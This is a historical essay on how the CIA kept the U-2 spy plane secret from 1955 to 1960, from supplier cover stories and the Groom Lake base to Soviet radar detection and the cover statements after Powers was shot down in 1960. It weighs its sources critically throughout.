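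The CIA was much stricter about the photographs, which were the reason for building the plane. Pedlow and Welzenbach consider the whole new system of compartments for these photographs the most important part of the U-2's security. They add that the strict control often made it harder for the CIA's own analysts to use them.

### The lens designer and the altimeter maker

Suppliers were harder to protect than the Skunk Works because they had their own staff, customers and habits. The CIA handled two of them in opposite ways.

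James Baker, who designed the U-2's lenses, was also designing secret lenses for the Air Force and unclassified ones for the Smithsonian Institution. Herbert Miller of Bissell's staff told him to do the U-2 work in the open and not to classify any of the papers. Miller thought special security measures would draw attention and slow Baker down. The CIA history calls this "hiding in the open" and judges it very successful, though the evidence it cites is an interview with Baker.

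Standard aerial cameras of the early 1950s could pick out objects 20 to 25 feet across from 33,000 feet. The U-2 had to pick out objects less than 10 feet across from more than twice that height, so it needed a camera almost four times as good. Baker used an IBM calculator at Boston University to trace light rays through possible lens designs, and ground the curved surfaces for one set of lenses himself. Those lenses resolved 60 lines per millimetre, against about 25 for existing ones. An outsider who saw the calculations would have learned that a Harvard astronomer was working on very sharp lenses, which would not have been surprising.

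Baker's papers could be open because they revealed little, but Baker himself knew a great deal. In January 1955 he flew to California to ask Johnson about the space in the camera bay and found that he needed six more inches. Johnson answered, "I'd sell my grandmother for six more inches!"

Johnson ordered altimeters calibrated to 80,000 feet from the Kollman Instrument Company, whose instruments went only to 45,000 feet. The order immediately attracted attention. CIA security officers quickly briefed several Kollman officials and supplied a cover story that the altimeters were for experimental rocket planes. The story was believable because American rocket planes had already flown above 80,000 feet. Pedlow and Welzenbach do not specify whether the briefed officials heard the truth or only the cover story.

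Baker could work openly because the U-2 job looked like the rest of his work. Openness could not have worked at Kollman, because a number in the order revealed how high the plane would fly, the most sensitive fact about its design. A false company name on the contract could not have hidden that number, which Kollman needed to make the instrument. The CIA therefore had to explain it, and each person it briefed could then leak the secret. When a supplier's ordinary work provides cover, special security only adds risk, but a customer with a strange request needs a reason ready before ordering. At Kollman, the CIA found a reason only after people had begun to wonder.

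The U-2 also needed a special fuel, because ordinary jet fuel would have boiled off at the heights it had to reach. General James Doolittle, a vice-president of Shell who had sat on the Technological Capabilities Panel, arranged for the company to develop a dense kerosene that boiled at 300 degrees Fahrenheit at sea level. Like Baker's, his double position was useful because it let the project approach a large company through someone who already knew the purpose of the request.

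Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the U-2's fuel needed petroleum by-products that Shell normally used to make its insect spray, Flit. They say Shell cut production of Flit to make several hundred thousand gallons of the fuel in the spring and summer of 1955, causing a nationwide shortage of the spray. Their account relies on interviews with Land, Bissell and James Cunningham, the project's administrative officer, not on Shell's records. The brand name also raises doubt, because Flit was a product of Standard Oil of New Jersey, one of Shell's competitors. Shell may have made a similar spray, and the officials may have used the best-known name for it.

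### Choosing Groom Lake

The CIA thought Edwards Air Force Base in California, the obvious place to test a new aircraft, was not secure enough for the U-2. According to *DREAMLAND* (Merlin, 2005), a history of the site chosen instead, Bissell and his Air Force deputy, Osmund Ritland, reviewed dozens of possibilities before Ritland remembered "a little X-shaped field" in southern Nevada, which he had flown over while working on nuclear weapons tests.

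On 12 April 1955 Bissell, Ritland and Johnson flew over Nevada in a small Beechcraft piloted by Tony LeVier, Lockheed's chief test pilot. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the party spotted an airstrip beside a dry salt flat called Groom Lake, and do not mention Ritland's memory of it. The men debated landing on the strip, but LeVier landed on the lakebed, which Bissell remembered as "as smooth as a billiard table". When they walked over to the strip, which had served a wartime gunnery range, they found that it had turned into ankle-deep dust. Landing there would probably have flipped the plane on to its nose and killed or injured the project's leaders.

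Johnson preferred another lakebed, which he called Site I, because Groom Lake was farther from Burbank and lay downwind of the proving ground where the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tested nuclear weapons. He had planned a small temporary camp at Site I for $200,000 to $225,000. The project then decided that it needed a much larger, permanent base, which he estimated would cost $450,000 at Site I and $832,000 at Groom Lake. He accepted Groom Lake, at 85 per cent more, largely because the AEC's restrictions would help keep the public from seeing the work.

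When Bissell returned to Washington, he found that Groom Lake was just outside the AEC's land. Richelson (2013) writes that Bissell asked the commission's chairman to take it over, that the chairman readily agreed, and that Eisenhower approved. Ritland drafted three memos, to Air Force headquarters, the AEC and the command that ran the surrounding gunnery range, so that practice firing would not interfere with the new base. Trevor Gardner signed them.

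Groom Lake did not become part of the nuclear test site straight away, although the CIA history and Richelson both write as if it did. The AEC told journalists in a booklet of May 1957 that unauthorised aircraft could not fly over the area, but that the area "has not been made a part of the Test Site". A public land order withdrew 38,400 acres around the base from public access only on 20 June 1958, a year after the U-2s had left. In 1955, before the land was formally transferred, the AEC was therefore lending the CIA its closed airspace, its building contractors and a good reason for keeping people away.

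The arrangement had a serious drawback, as Johnson had feared. The proving ground was quiet for the first two years, while the AEC held its full-scale tests in the Pacific. When testing returned to Nevada in 1957, the staff at Groom Lake had to evacuate before each explosion. If the AEC postponed a test, as it often did, they had to evacuate again. On 5 July 1957 a 74-kiloton explosion, the most powerful airburst ever in the continental United States, broke windows and buckled the metal doors of two buildings at the base, about 14 miles away. By then U-2 testing had moved to Edwards, which the CIA had originally avoided.

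### A base announced to the press

Lockheed had no licence to build on the nuclear proving ground, so it gave its drawings to Silas Mason, a construction company that had one. Lockheed hid its identity behind an invented firm called CLJ, after Johnson's initials. On 4 May Johnson, LeVier and the foreman Dorsey Kammerer marked out a 5,000-foot runway with a compass and surveying equipment. By July the base had three hangars, a control tower, a mess hall and a cinema. Johnson called it Paradise Ranch, a name he later described as "a dirty trick to lure workers to the program".

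The government publicly acknowledged the construction. On 18 May 1955 the manager of the AEC's Las Vegas office announced "a small, satellite Nevada Test Site installation" with a runway, dormitories and a few buildings for equipment. The release went to a dozen newspapers, four radio stations and two television stations. In October a reporter from the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* asked how the work was going, and the AEC replied that building would continue into 1956. Merlin cites these statements in *It's No Secret* to argue that the base was never classified.

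Merlin is right that the base's existence was public, but that was the least important thing to hide. The release did not mention the CIA, Lockheed or a new aircraft, and a remote runway was easy to overlook next to a nuclear test site. Reporters would probably have been much more interested in a base that the AEC refused to discuss.

Lockheed removed the first U-2's wings and tail, wrapped the plane in tarpaulins and flew it to the site on 25 July in a large Air Force transport. When testing began on 1 August, LeVier was only supposed to taxi the plane, but at 70 knots the long wings lifted it off the ground. It bounced, came down again and burst its tyres, with little other damage. LeVier said afterwards that he had trouble judging his height because the lakebed had no markings. He had proposed marking four three-mile runways on it for $450, but Johnson had refused, saying there was no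 money.

On 4 August LeVier made the first planned flight and needed six attempts to land. Johnson, following in another plane, told him to touch down on the front wheels, and five times the U-2 bounced back into the air or failed to settle. LeVier had argued all along for landing on the tail wheel first, and on the sixth attempt he did so and landed almost perfectly. Ten minutes later a thunderstorm dropped two inches of rain and flooded the lakebed. Johnson held the "official" first flight on 8 August, with visitors from Washington watching.

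### Pilots without uniforms

The CIA first tried to find foreign pilots, as Dulles had proposed and Eisenhower wanted. The official history's account of this is still partly blacked out, but according to Chris Pocock's notes in Richelson, the recruits were Greek and the CIA probably considered at least one Polish pilot too. Language was a difficulty, and the few recruits who reached Groom Lake made only a handful of U-2 flights. They were out of the programme by the autumn of 1955.

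Bissell turned to fighter pilots from Strategic Air Command who held reserve commissions, because regular officers could not resign as easily. The pilots left the Air Force and became civilian employees, a process officials called "sheep-dipping". The CIA offered them high salaries, and the Air Force promised that they could return to their units without losing their turn for promotion. Their resignations were real, but the promise to take them back made them less civilian than they appeared, and anyone who asked about a pilot's previous or next job could have discovered the sponsor.

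### The crash of 17 November 1955

Each new aircraft that arrived at Groom Lake needed more Lockheed staff, and regular travel by large numbers of workers from Burbank into the Nevada desert would have made people curious. The project staff decided to fly the workers in on Monday morning and home on Friday evening. An Air Force C-54 transport began a scheduled service on 3 October 1955, which also carried supplies and visitors. Cunningham named the service "Bissell's Narrow-Gauge Airline".

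On 17 November the C-54, whose flights were meant to protect the project's secrecy, crashed near the top of Mount Charleston, about 20 miles west of Las Vegas, and killed all 14 people on board. They included the project's security officer, William Marr, four of his staff, and people from Lockheed and the camera maker Hycon. Pedlow and Welzenbach call it the greatest single loss of life in the U-2 programme. Lockheed then took over the route with its own aircraft.

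The crash was front-page news in Las Vegas and Los Angeles for several days. Officials told reporters the plane had been heading for Indian Springs, an Air Force field in Nevada. But when a *Review-Journal* reporter called Indian Springs, the commanding officer said he had not been expecting it. The reporter suggested the plane had been going to "Groom Lake, a top secret base", and two days later another article stated this as fact. In December the Air Force's unclassified accident report gave the destination as "Watertown Airstrip", the base's name in official documents.

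The cover story failed because nobody had given it to the one man a reporter was sure to ask. The X-17 request had also come from people who had not been told. Still, the damage was limited. Newspaper readers learned of a secret base at Groom Lake and that people flew to it, but the articles Merlin quotes don't mention a spy plane or the CIA.

### Albuquerque

Bissell and Ritland had prepared better for an emergency involving the U-2 itself. Early in the programme they arranged for sealed orders to go to every air base in the continental United States on what to do if a U-2 had to land there. A base commander would learn about the aircraft only if it was about to arrive.

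Lockheed had only been able to get a less powerful version of the J57 engine than Johnson wanted, and it tended to flame out, meaning that its fire went out in the thin air. On 22 September 1955 a U-2's engine flamed out at 64,000 feet, restarted briefly and failed again, and the pilot had to descend to 35,000 feet before he could relight it. Pilots called the part of the climb between 57,000 and 65,000 feet "the badlands".

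On 14 April 1956, in a week when U-2s were crossing the United States to test their cameras, Jacob Kratt's engine flamed out over the Mississippi River. He restarted it, but it failed again with violent vibrations. He was over Arkansas when the project office radioed to ask how far he could glide, and he thought he could reach Albuquerque, New Mexico. Cunningham telephoned Geary at the Pentagon, and Geary had an Air Force general call the commander of Kirtland Air Force Base, beside Albuquerque, about the sealed orders. The commander was to expect an unusual aircraft within half an hour, keep everyone away from it and get it into a hangar.

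Half an hour later the commander called back to ask where the U-2 was, and saw it land while he was speaking. "It's not a plane, it's a glider!" he said. One of the air policemen who surrounded it thought Kratt, in his pressure suit, looked like a man from Mars.

Some of this cannot have happened as told. Johnson had calculated that the plane could glide 244 nautical miles (about 280 statute miles) from 70,000 feet, but Albuquerque is nearly 700 miles from even the western edge of Arkansas. Kratt reported covering more than 900 miles after the first flameout, more than 300 of them gliding. That leaves up to 600 miles under power, so the engine must have run for much longer than the story implies. The account comes from CIA historians' interviews with Bissell, Cunningham and Geary in the 1980s, and the three men probably merged events that took place over several hours.

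The outline is still convincing, and the sealed orders worked. The commander and his police saw the plane's shape and the pilot's strange suit, so a small group learned something of the design, but they did not need to know who owned the plane or what it was for. The commander also had instructions to follow, whereas his counterpart at Indian Springs had to answer a reporter without any.

### Lights in the sky

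The U-2 tests were secret, but people could still see the aircraft. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the tests led to a "tremendous increase" in reports of unidentified flying objects (UFOs), especially from airline pilots flying west in the early evening. In the mid-1950s most airliners flew between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, and few people believed that anyone could fly above 60,000. After the sun had set for an airliner at 20,000 feet, it still shone on a U-2 far above, whose bare silver wings could look like a fiery object. Observers also reported glints in daylight.

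Many of the reports went to Operation Blue Book, the Air Force's UFO investigation, based in Ohio. Its investigators regularly called Bissell's staff to compare sightings with the U-2's flight logs. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that this let the investigators eliminate most of the reports. They also write that the U-2 and later the A-12, code-named OXCART, accounted for more than half of all UFO reports in the late 1950s and most of the 1960s.

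The history cites only information from Cunningham for this passage. He was in a position to know about the telephone calls, but he had left the U-2 project by the mid-1960s. The history gives no count of sightings matched to flights. Pocock did not comment on the UFO claim in his notes, but he warned that the history contains mistakes besides those he listed.

Bruce Maccabee, an optical physicist who studied UFO reports, called the CIA's explanation preposterous in a 1997 essay, and the Air Force's yearly totals partly support him. Blue Book received 1,501 reports in 1952, three years before the U-2 flew. It received 545 in 1955 and 670 in 1956, a rise but not a tremendous one. The total passed 1,000 in 1957, but many of those reports came in the weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October.

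The evening effect is also real but brief, because at Nevada's latitude the sun sets on a plane at 60,000 feet only about ten minutes later than on one directly below it at 20,000 feet. A few dozen aircraft, many of them soon based abroad, would have had to be in the right place during those minutes very often to produce half of the country's UFO reports. U-2s surely caused some sightings, perhaps a large share of those that airline pilots reported near the test routes, but it is hard to believe that they caused "more than half" over a decade.

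Historians may never get a better figure, because the U-2 was secret. Blue Book's staff could not tell people who wrote in that they had seen one, so they had to close those cases without giving the true cause.

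## The U-2's cover story and what the Soviet Union knew, 1956 to 1960

The CIA could keep most strangers away from the U-2 at Groom Lake, but it had much less control over the foreign airfields from which the plane would fly towards the Soviet Union. Anyone who saw its long wings and odd landing gear there would wonder what it was for, so in February 1956 Bissell and his staff began to prepare a cover story.

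### The weather squadrons

The cover story presented the U-2 as a research plane studying high-altitude weather for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian agency that became NASA in 1958. Many offices had to agree to the story, because everyone a reporter might telephone had to repeat it. Pedlow and Welzenbach list Air Force intelligence, the Air Weather Service, two regional Air Force commands, the U-2 project officers at Strategic Air Command and Air Force headquarters, and Hugh Dryden, NACA's senior official. The CIA also consulted its scientific advisers. The offices had approved the story by the end of March. Weather was an awkward choice, because the Air Force had just used the same excuse for camera balloons that the Soviet Union recovered and exhibited in Moscow.

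On 7 May 1956 NACA announced that the Air Weather Service would fly an aircraft developed by Lockheed to study the jet stream, clouds, winds, temperatures and cosmic rays at heights up to 55,000 feet. The announcement made the plane's existence public, along with the name of its maker, which the CIA had hidden from the builders of Groom Lake a year earlier. NACA concealed the plane's purpose, its sponsor and its real ceiling of about 72,000 feet. The best Soviet fighters of the time could barely reach 55,000 feet.

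The CIA gave its flying units names to match the cover story. Detachment A, the first to go abroad, was publicly called the 1st Weather Reconnaissance Squadron, Provisional. "Provisional" was useful because provisional Air Force units did not have to report to higher headquarters. The detachment reached Lakenheath, an American-run base in England, by 4 May, but the British government soon had second thoughts. Pocock's notes in Richelson connect these with the "Frogman Incident", in which a British naval diver vanished near a Soviet cruiser visiting Portsmouth that April.

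On 11 June Bissell moved the unit to Wiesbaden, one of the busiest airfields in West Germany, without telling the West German authorities. People there noticed the strange planes too. In October the detachment moved again, to a renovated base at Giebelstadt, where its staff saw a long black limousine from the Soviet bloc parked at the end of the runway whenever a U-2 took off. The cover story about cosmic rays could not stop observers from recording the take-off times.

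### A proposal to tell the truth

Bissell also wanted a plan for the loss of a plane over hostile territory. He told his cover officer that they should at least try "to be prepared for the worst in a really orderly fashion". The officer drew up emergency procedures based on the weather story, and Bissell approved them.

On 21 June, the day after the first U-2 flight over Eastern Europe, Bissell discussed these procedures with Colonel Goodpaster, Killian and Land. Killian and Land disagreed with him, arguing that if the Soviet Union brought down a U-2, the United States should not try to deny responsibility but should say it was flying over the Soviet Union "to guard against surprise attack". The group set this idea aside for further thought, but according to Pedlow and Welzenbach it never received any. The project staff then drafted statements for various cases. Even if the pilot was captured,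 the government was to keep to the weather story.

The two plans made different assumptions about what the Soviet Union would be able to prove. The weather story would be believable after a crash only if the pilot was dead and the wreckage revealed little. Allen Dulles assured Eisenhower that this was roughly what would happen, and Goodpaster later recalled being told that the plane would almost certainly disintegrate and that no pilot would live. Yet the project staff prepared for the possibility that a pilot would survive. After hearing how the Soviet secret police tortured captured agents, Bissell and Cunningham obtained glass capsules of cyanide and offered one to each pilot before a mission.

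### What officials believed about Soviet radar

The argument that the Soviet Union might not notice the flights helped persuade Eisenhower to accept them. The CIA based this argument on a 1952 study of Soviet radars from the Second World War and on 1955 tests with American radars. The testers did not know that the American radars were worse than the Soviet ones at detecting very high targets.

On 28 May 1956 the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence issued a better forecast. The Office estimated that Soviet radar would detect a plane above 55,000 feet from 20 to 150 miles away, and concluded that "detection can therefore be assumed". But it doubted that Soviet operators could track the plane consistently, which they would need to do to guide fighters towards it. Dulles met Eisenhower about the U-2 that day. Pedlow and Welzenbach judge that the study made little impression on the project's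 leaders, who still believed that the Soviet Union might get only vague indications of a flight.

In June Eisenhower approved ten days of flights over the Soviet Union. Before they began, Bissell used existing permission for Air Force flights over Eastern Europe to send a U-2 over Poland and East Germany. On 2 July he told the President that radar had detected the plane, but that the operators had misread its height as only 42,000 feet. Eisenhower replied that it was "urgent" to find out whether radar had also tracked the latest flights.

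### Ten days in July

On 4 July 1956 Hervey Stockman took off from Wiesbaden and flew over Poland, Belorussia and Leningrad. Carmine Vito flew over Moscow the next day. When Dulles heard the routes, he said "Oh my Lord" and asked whether that had been wise for a first attempt. Bissell answered that the first was the safest.

Eisenhower ordered the flights to stop if there was any sign that the Soviet Union had "discovered or tracked" one. Dulles and Bissell said the radar reports would take another 36 hours and asked whether they could continue meanwhile. Goodpaster thought they could, "at the maximum rate until the first evidence of tracking was received". The reports arrived on 6 July and showed that Soviet operators had detected both planes and sent up fighters, but had lost the planes for long stretches, especially around Moscow and Leningrad. On a strict reading of the President's order,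 detection alone should have stopped the programme, but the CIA counted only tracking and flew three more missions on 9 and 10 July.

The Soviet protest reached the American embassy in Moscow on 10 July, six days after Stockman's flight. It gave details of the first two routes but left out Moscow and Leningrad. It also called the intruder a "twin-engine medium bomber of the United States Air Force", although the U-2 had one engine and belonged to the CIA. Goodpaster telephoned Bissell that evening and told him to stop the overflights.

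The American reply of 19 July denied that any "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union on those days. This was literally true, because the planes and pilots were officially civilian. The Air Force could not use this evasion. When three of its RB-57D bombers photographed Vladivostok that December and Moscow protested, Secretary of State Dulles first said, "We cannot deny it", but the published reply claimed that the only authorised Air Force flights in the area had been normal training. Civilian sponsorship let Washington give a misleading answer about the U-2 without telling a direct lie, although it probably fooled no one in Moscow.

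The State Department printed the Soviet note and its own reply in its *Bulletin* on 30 July 1956. American readers could learn that the Soviet Union was complaining of deep flights over its territory, but not that the complaint was true. Eisenhower was uneasy about keeping the truth from the public. He had told Allen Dulles on 19 July that Soviet protests were one thing, but that "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another".

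### Why radar exposed the flights but not the plane

The CIA could not hide the flights from Soviet radar, and the routes made their purpose plain. But a radar echo gives little idea of an aircraft's shape, and in 1956 Soviet operators seem to have had trouble even measuring its altitude. The MiG-15 and MiG-17 fighters sent after the U-2s could not get close enough for their pilots to get more than a glimpse. CIA photointerpreters later found tiny images of the fighters in the U-2s' film, climbing, rolling over and falling away.

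Soviet leaders were also expecting a different plane. In *The U-2 Program*, Orlov, who recalls the period as a colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, describes a picnic after the Moscow air show of 24 June 1956. Khrushchev told General Twining, the visiting chief of the US Air Force, "We will get all of your Canberras", and called them "flying coffins". The Canberra was a twin-engined bomber that the Americans and British used for reconnaissance. A fortnight later the Soviet note described a plane of that kind, so Soviet officers had probably matched a vague radar echo to the intruder they already knew about.

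Orlov, writing some forty years later and partly from memory, says that Soviet radar followed the flights of 9 and 10 July, with some gaps, at between 16 and 20 kilometres, or about 52,000 to 66,000 feet. Even if exact, these figures do not show that Soviet operators already knew the U-2's height. They cover a range of 14,000 feet, much of it within a Canberra's reach, and the top of the range is still below the 69,000 feet at which Pedlow and Welzenbach say the U-2s flew. For the flights of 1957 Orlov gives 62,000 to 69,000 feet, which is much closer. Soviet operators were apparently learning the plane's height from the flights, and the CIA could do little to stop them.

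The Soviet government told its own people little about the overflights. When Francis Gary Powers crossed into Soviet Armenia on 20 November 1956, Moscow protested in a secret note, and it did not protest some later flights at all. It presumably did not want to reveal that foreign planes were crossing the country and that its air defence could not stop them. For nearly four years, both governments had reason to keep the flights secret from the public, even though each knew that the other was aware of them.

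### Project RAINBOW

In early August 1956, with the President losing enthusiasm, Bissell asked Land's committee to help make the U-2 harder to detect by radar. One member, the Harvard physicist Edward Purcell, had ideas about how to do this. The CIA set up an institute near Boston to develop them, and the engineer Frank Rodgers, formerly of MIT, turned Purcell's theory into equipment. The CIA called the work Project RAINBOW.

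The team first tried the "trapeze". Mechanics fixed poles to the wings, at first bamboo and later fibreglass, and strung thin wire between them around the aircraft. The wire carried beads of ferrite, a magnetic material, at precise intervals. The wire and beads were supposed to trap incoming radar pulses at about 70 megahertz, a wavelength of some four metres, or weaken them until the echo was too faint to register. The other device, "wallpaper", was a plastic sheet containing a printed circuit that absorbed pulses between 65 and 85 megahertz. The team glued it to parts of the nose, fuselage and tail.

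Both devices worked only near the frequencies they were tuned for, and some Soviet radars operated above or below that band. The devices also hurt the plane's performance. The trapeze lowered the U-2's altitude by 1,500 feet, and the plane relied on altitude to stay out of reach of fighters. Johnson disliked anything that made his aircraft worse, and people on the project called the modified planes "dirty birds".

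The wallpaper was more dangerous because it insulated the engine. On 2 April 1957, during a test flight in Nevada, it made the engine of Article 341, the first U-2 built, overheat and go out. The Lockheed test pilot, Robert Sieker, could not restart it. He jumped, but the plane's tail struck and killed him. Pedlow and Welzenbach date the testing of wallpaper to early 1958, which cannot be right if wallpaper caused this crash. After Sieker's death, Johnson proposed a large boom that could hold a whole airframe 50 feet above the ground, so that engineers could measure its radar echo without flying it.

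On 6 May 1957 Bissell told Eisenhower that with the new anti-radar devices the "majority of incidents would be undetected". This was one reason the President allowed flights over parts of the Soviet Union to resume. Dirty birds, the U-2s fitted with the devices, made nine of these flights. In September 1957 radar tracked one over the Kamchatka peninsula, and five fighters trailed it. After another crossed the Soviet Far East on 1 March 1958, Moscow protested within days and in April sent a memorandum describing the flight in detail. Eisenhower had already stopped the overflights on 7 March, and they did not resume for sixteen months. The CIA gave up the devices, and Lockheed later had to design the A-12 from the start to reduce its radar echo.

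Camouflage paint was a simpler change and probably helped the pilots more. They had watched MiGs dive to gain speed and then zoom up towards them, and said they felt like ducks in a shooting gallery in their bare silver planes. Johnson had left the U-2 unpainted to save weight. By late 1957 he accepted that it needed camouflage, and Lockheed settled on matt blue-black paint, which reduced the plane's altitude by 250 feet.

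### What newspapers and hobbyists printed

Searchers took four days to find the wreck of Sieker's plane, and the size of the search attracted reporters. On 12 April 1957 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* ran an article under the headline "Secrecy Veils High-Altitude Research Jet; Lockheed U-2 Called Super Snooper". An experiment meant to hide the plane from Soviet radar had therefore publicized its name, its maker and a strong hint of its purpose, although the headline still matched the cover story in calling it a research jet.

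Aircraft enthusiasts also took an interest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Down* (2019), *Model Airplane News* printed a short article with drawings in March 1958, and the 1959 edition of *Jane's All the World's Aircraft*, the standard reference book, listed the U-2 as a weather research plane. These publications revealed some of the plane's design but not the CIA's role, so outsiders could still believe the official account of what it did.

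### Popov's warning

Soviet intelligence may also have had help from someone with inside knowledge. The usual evidence is a remark by Richard Helms, a senior officer in the CIA's clandestine service, which Orlov takes from Michael Beschloss's book *Mayday*. Helms recalled that "it brought me right out of my seat" when the CIA's agent Pyotr Popov reported that the Russians had gathered a great deal of information about the U-2.

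Popov, a major in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, was well placed to hear such things. *Popov*, an internal CIA history released in part in 2022, describes how he approached an American vice-consul in Vienna on New Year's Day 1953 with a letter offering "certain services". He spied for the CIA in Vienna and then Germany until November 1958. His job was recruiting and running agents, so he probably heard about the U-2 from colleagues. The released parts of the history do not mention the plane, but long stretches are missing, so little can be concluded from that.

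Newman goes further in *The Molehunt and LHO's Defection*, where he writes that Popov warned his CIA case officer in April 1958 that a Soviet agent inside the CIA had betrayed much of the plane's technical data. He includes this in a disputed theory that CIA officers later used the file on Lee Harvey Oswald, the former marine accused of killing President Kennedy, as bait for the traitor. As Orlov quotes him, Helms said how much the Russians knew but not how they had found out.

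Oswald is another suspect. In an interview for New York's *The War of the Moles*, the writer Edward Jay Epstein said that he had found 104 marines who had known or worked with Oswald in Japan. Oswald was a radar operator at Atsugi, where the CIA based some of its U-2s. He often saw the planes take off and land, and heard their pilots radio for high-altitude weather information. But he defected to the Soviet Union only in October 1959, eighteen months after Newman's date for the warning. He could have been responsible for the leak only if he had passed on what he knew while still in Japan, and working near the plane is weak evidence that he did.

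The Russians could learn a good deal about the U-2 without a traitor, from their own radar records, observers near the bases and the American press. Popov probably reported that the GRU knew a lot about the plane, since Helms had no obvious reason to invent the story. The case that there was a spy inside the project is much weaker.

### What secrecy cost at home

Few people in Washington could weigh the programme's risks or use the intelligence it gathered. On 24 February 1956 Dulles described the U-2 to two senators, Leverett Saltonstall and Richard Russell, the ranking members of the Senate Armed Services Committee. On their advice he later briefed two members of the House Appropriations Committee, John Taber and Clarence Cannon. For the next four years these four were the only members of Congress who officially knew. The House Armed Services Committee, which had its own subcommittee on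 the CIA, was not told until after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2.

Meanwhile Congress was arguing over Soviet bombers. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force had flown ten Bison bombers past, then circled them back out of sight for another pass, so observers reported more than thirty. Early in 1956, General Twining told a Senate committee that Bisons already outnumbered B-52s, the newest American heavy bombers. The Air Force believed the Soviet Union had almost a hundred Bisons.

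The flights of July 1956 photographed nine bases for long-range bombers and found no Bisons at any of them. The White House could now refuse Air Force requests for extra B-52s. But when the CIA issued lower estimates in November, it could not reveal their source. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more funding. Others thought the White House had ordered lower ones to cut spending. Officials could have answered both suspicions with the photographs, but they had to keep them secret.

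The restrictions also applied inside the CIA. Its Office of Security cleared posts instead of people, so an analyst could enter the guarded room where the photographs were kept only while he held one of the listed jobs. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, the office also barred U-2 information from CIA publications. These rules kept the photographs, which the government took great risks to obtain, from some of the people whose job was to interpret Soviet strength.

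The argument over Soviet missiles was worse. The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October, and Khrushchev then boasted of mass-producing missiles. In February 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many intercontinental missiles as the United States in the early 1960s. He also pressed Eisenhower for more U-2 flights, saying that Senator Stuart Symington and other critics would not believe Dulles's reassurances without proof such as photographs. In January 1960 Dulles, Twining and the new Defense Secretary gave the Senate three different figures for deployed Soviet missiles. Dulles based his partly on U-2 evidence, which he could not reveal, and senators questioned him sharply.

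He left the hearings determined to get more flights. New photographs might settle the matter among the intelligence agencies, but he could not have shown them to Symington, who was not one of the four members who knew about the plane. Keeping the evidence secret had prolonged the dispute and so increased the pressure for more flights.

### The silence before May Day

Eisenhower allowed few flights deep into Soviet territory after 1957. Among other measures against exposure, he brought in British pilots, who flew two missions over the Soviet Union, on 6 December 1959 and 5 February 1960. According to the CIA history, he hoped this would confuse Moscow about who was responsible for a particular flight. Moscow did not protest either mission.

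On 14 March 1960 Colonel William Burke, who was running Bissell's office day to day, passed on an Air Force warning that the new Soviet anti-aircraft missile had a high probability of hitting a plane at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough notice. On 9 April a U-2 photographed missile and nuclear test sites for more than six hours. Soviet radar detected it early, but no missile reached it and the Soviet Union did not protest. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, later said of this silence, "This was virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie."

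According to Orlov, Khrushchev was furious, and the leadership set up a commission, on which Orlov served, to find out why the air defence forces had failed. It discovered that a listening post in the Transcaucasus had picked up signs of the flight several days in advance but had not passed them on. The authorities punished generals and other officers. The air defence staff prepared for the next flight by charting the routes that future U-2s were likely to take, while in Washington the lack of a protest looked like a sign that the flights could continue.

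Eisenhower agreed to one more flight but set a deadline of 1 May, because he was due to meet Khrushchev and the British and French leaders in Paris on the 16th. Bad weather delayed the flight until that day. Powers was to fly about 3,800 miles from Peshawar in Pakistan to Bodø in Norway, in the first U-2 mission planned to cross the whole Soviet Union instead of turning back. Pedlow and Welzenbach count it as the 24th deep flight over the country, and Air & Space Forces Magazine counts it as the 26th.

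On the May Day holiday there was little military traffic, and Soviet controllers banned civilian flights over much of the country. Radar picked up the U-2 when it was still 15 miles south of the border. Khrushchev and his colleagues kept telephoning Marshal Biryuzov, the head of the air defence forces, who shouted that if he could become a missile he would bring the intruder down himself. One fighter was not armed for an interception, so controllers ordered its pilot to ram the U-2, but he never saw it.

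About four and a half hours into the flight, near Sverdlovsk, a missile exploded close behind Powers's plane at 70,500 feet. Another hit a Soviet fighter that had gone up to intercept him. Powers escaped from the falling U-2 but could not reach the switches for its destruction charge. Eisenhower had believed such a charge would destroy the evidence, but it held only two and a half pounds of explosive and was meant to wreck the camera. Powers was also carrying a Defense Department identity card. He had destroyed his own map, but the ground crew had left a copy in his pack with the route marked from Pakistan to Norway.

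### Eleven days of cover statements

CIA officers learned within hours that Soviet radar had stopped following the plane. They assumed that nobody could survive a crash from that height and used the weather story, changed so that the plane appeared to have flown from Turkey, which concealed Pakistan's role.

| Date, 1960 | What Washington announced | What Moscow disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 May | A weather plane is missing over Turkey after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen | Nothing |
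| 5 May | The pilot got lost on a routine flight near the Caucasus | Khrushchev reports shooting down a spy plane near Sverdlovsk but does not mention the pilot |
| 7 May | The plane deliberately entered Soviet airspace | The pilot is alive and has admitted spying |
| 11 May | Eisenhower takes full responsibility | The wreckage is on display in Moscow |
| 16 May | Overflights have stopped, but the President will not apologise | Khrushchev demands an apology, and the Paris meeting collapses |

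Khrushchev deliberately concealed that Powers, the pilot, was alive. He wrote in his memoirs that as long as the Americans thought Powers was dead, they would keep repeating that the plane had strayed. Yakov Malik, a deputy foreign minister, nearly exposed this at a reception on the evening of 5 May, when he let slip to a Swedish diplomat that the pilot was still being questioned and the American ambassador overheard him. The ambassador cabled Washington, but the State Department and NASA had already issued that day's false statement.

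The CIA had its own evidence that a pilot and much of a plane could survive. In December 1956 a U-2 broke up over Arizona. Its pilot was sucked out at 28,000 feet, but his parachute opened automatically and he landed unhurt. Lockheed was able to use the wreck of Sieker's plane to build another for about $185,000. Pedlow and Welzenbach reasonably blame overconfidence after almost four years of success, but the assumption that the pilot would die had been part of the plan since 1956.

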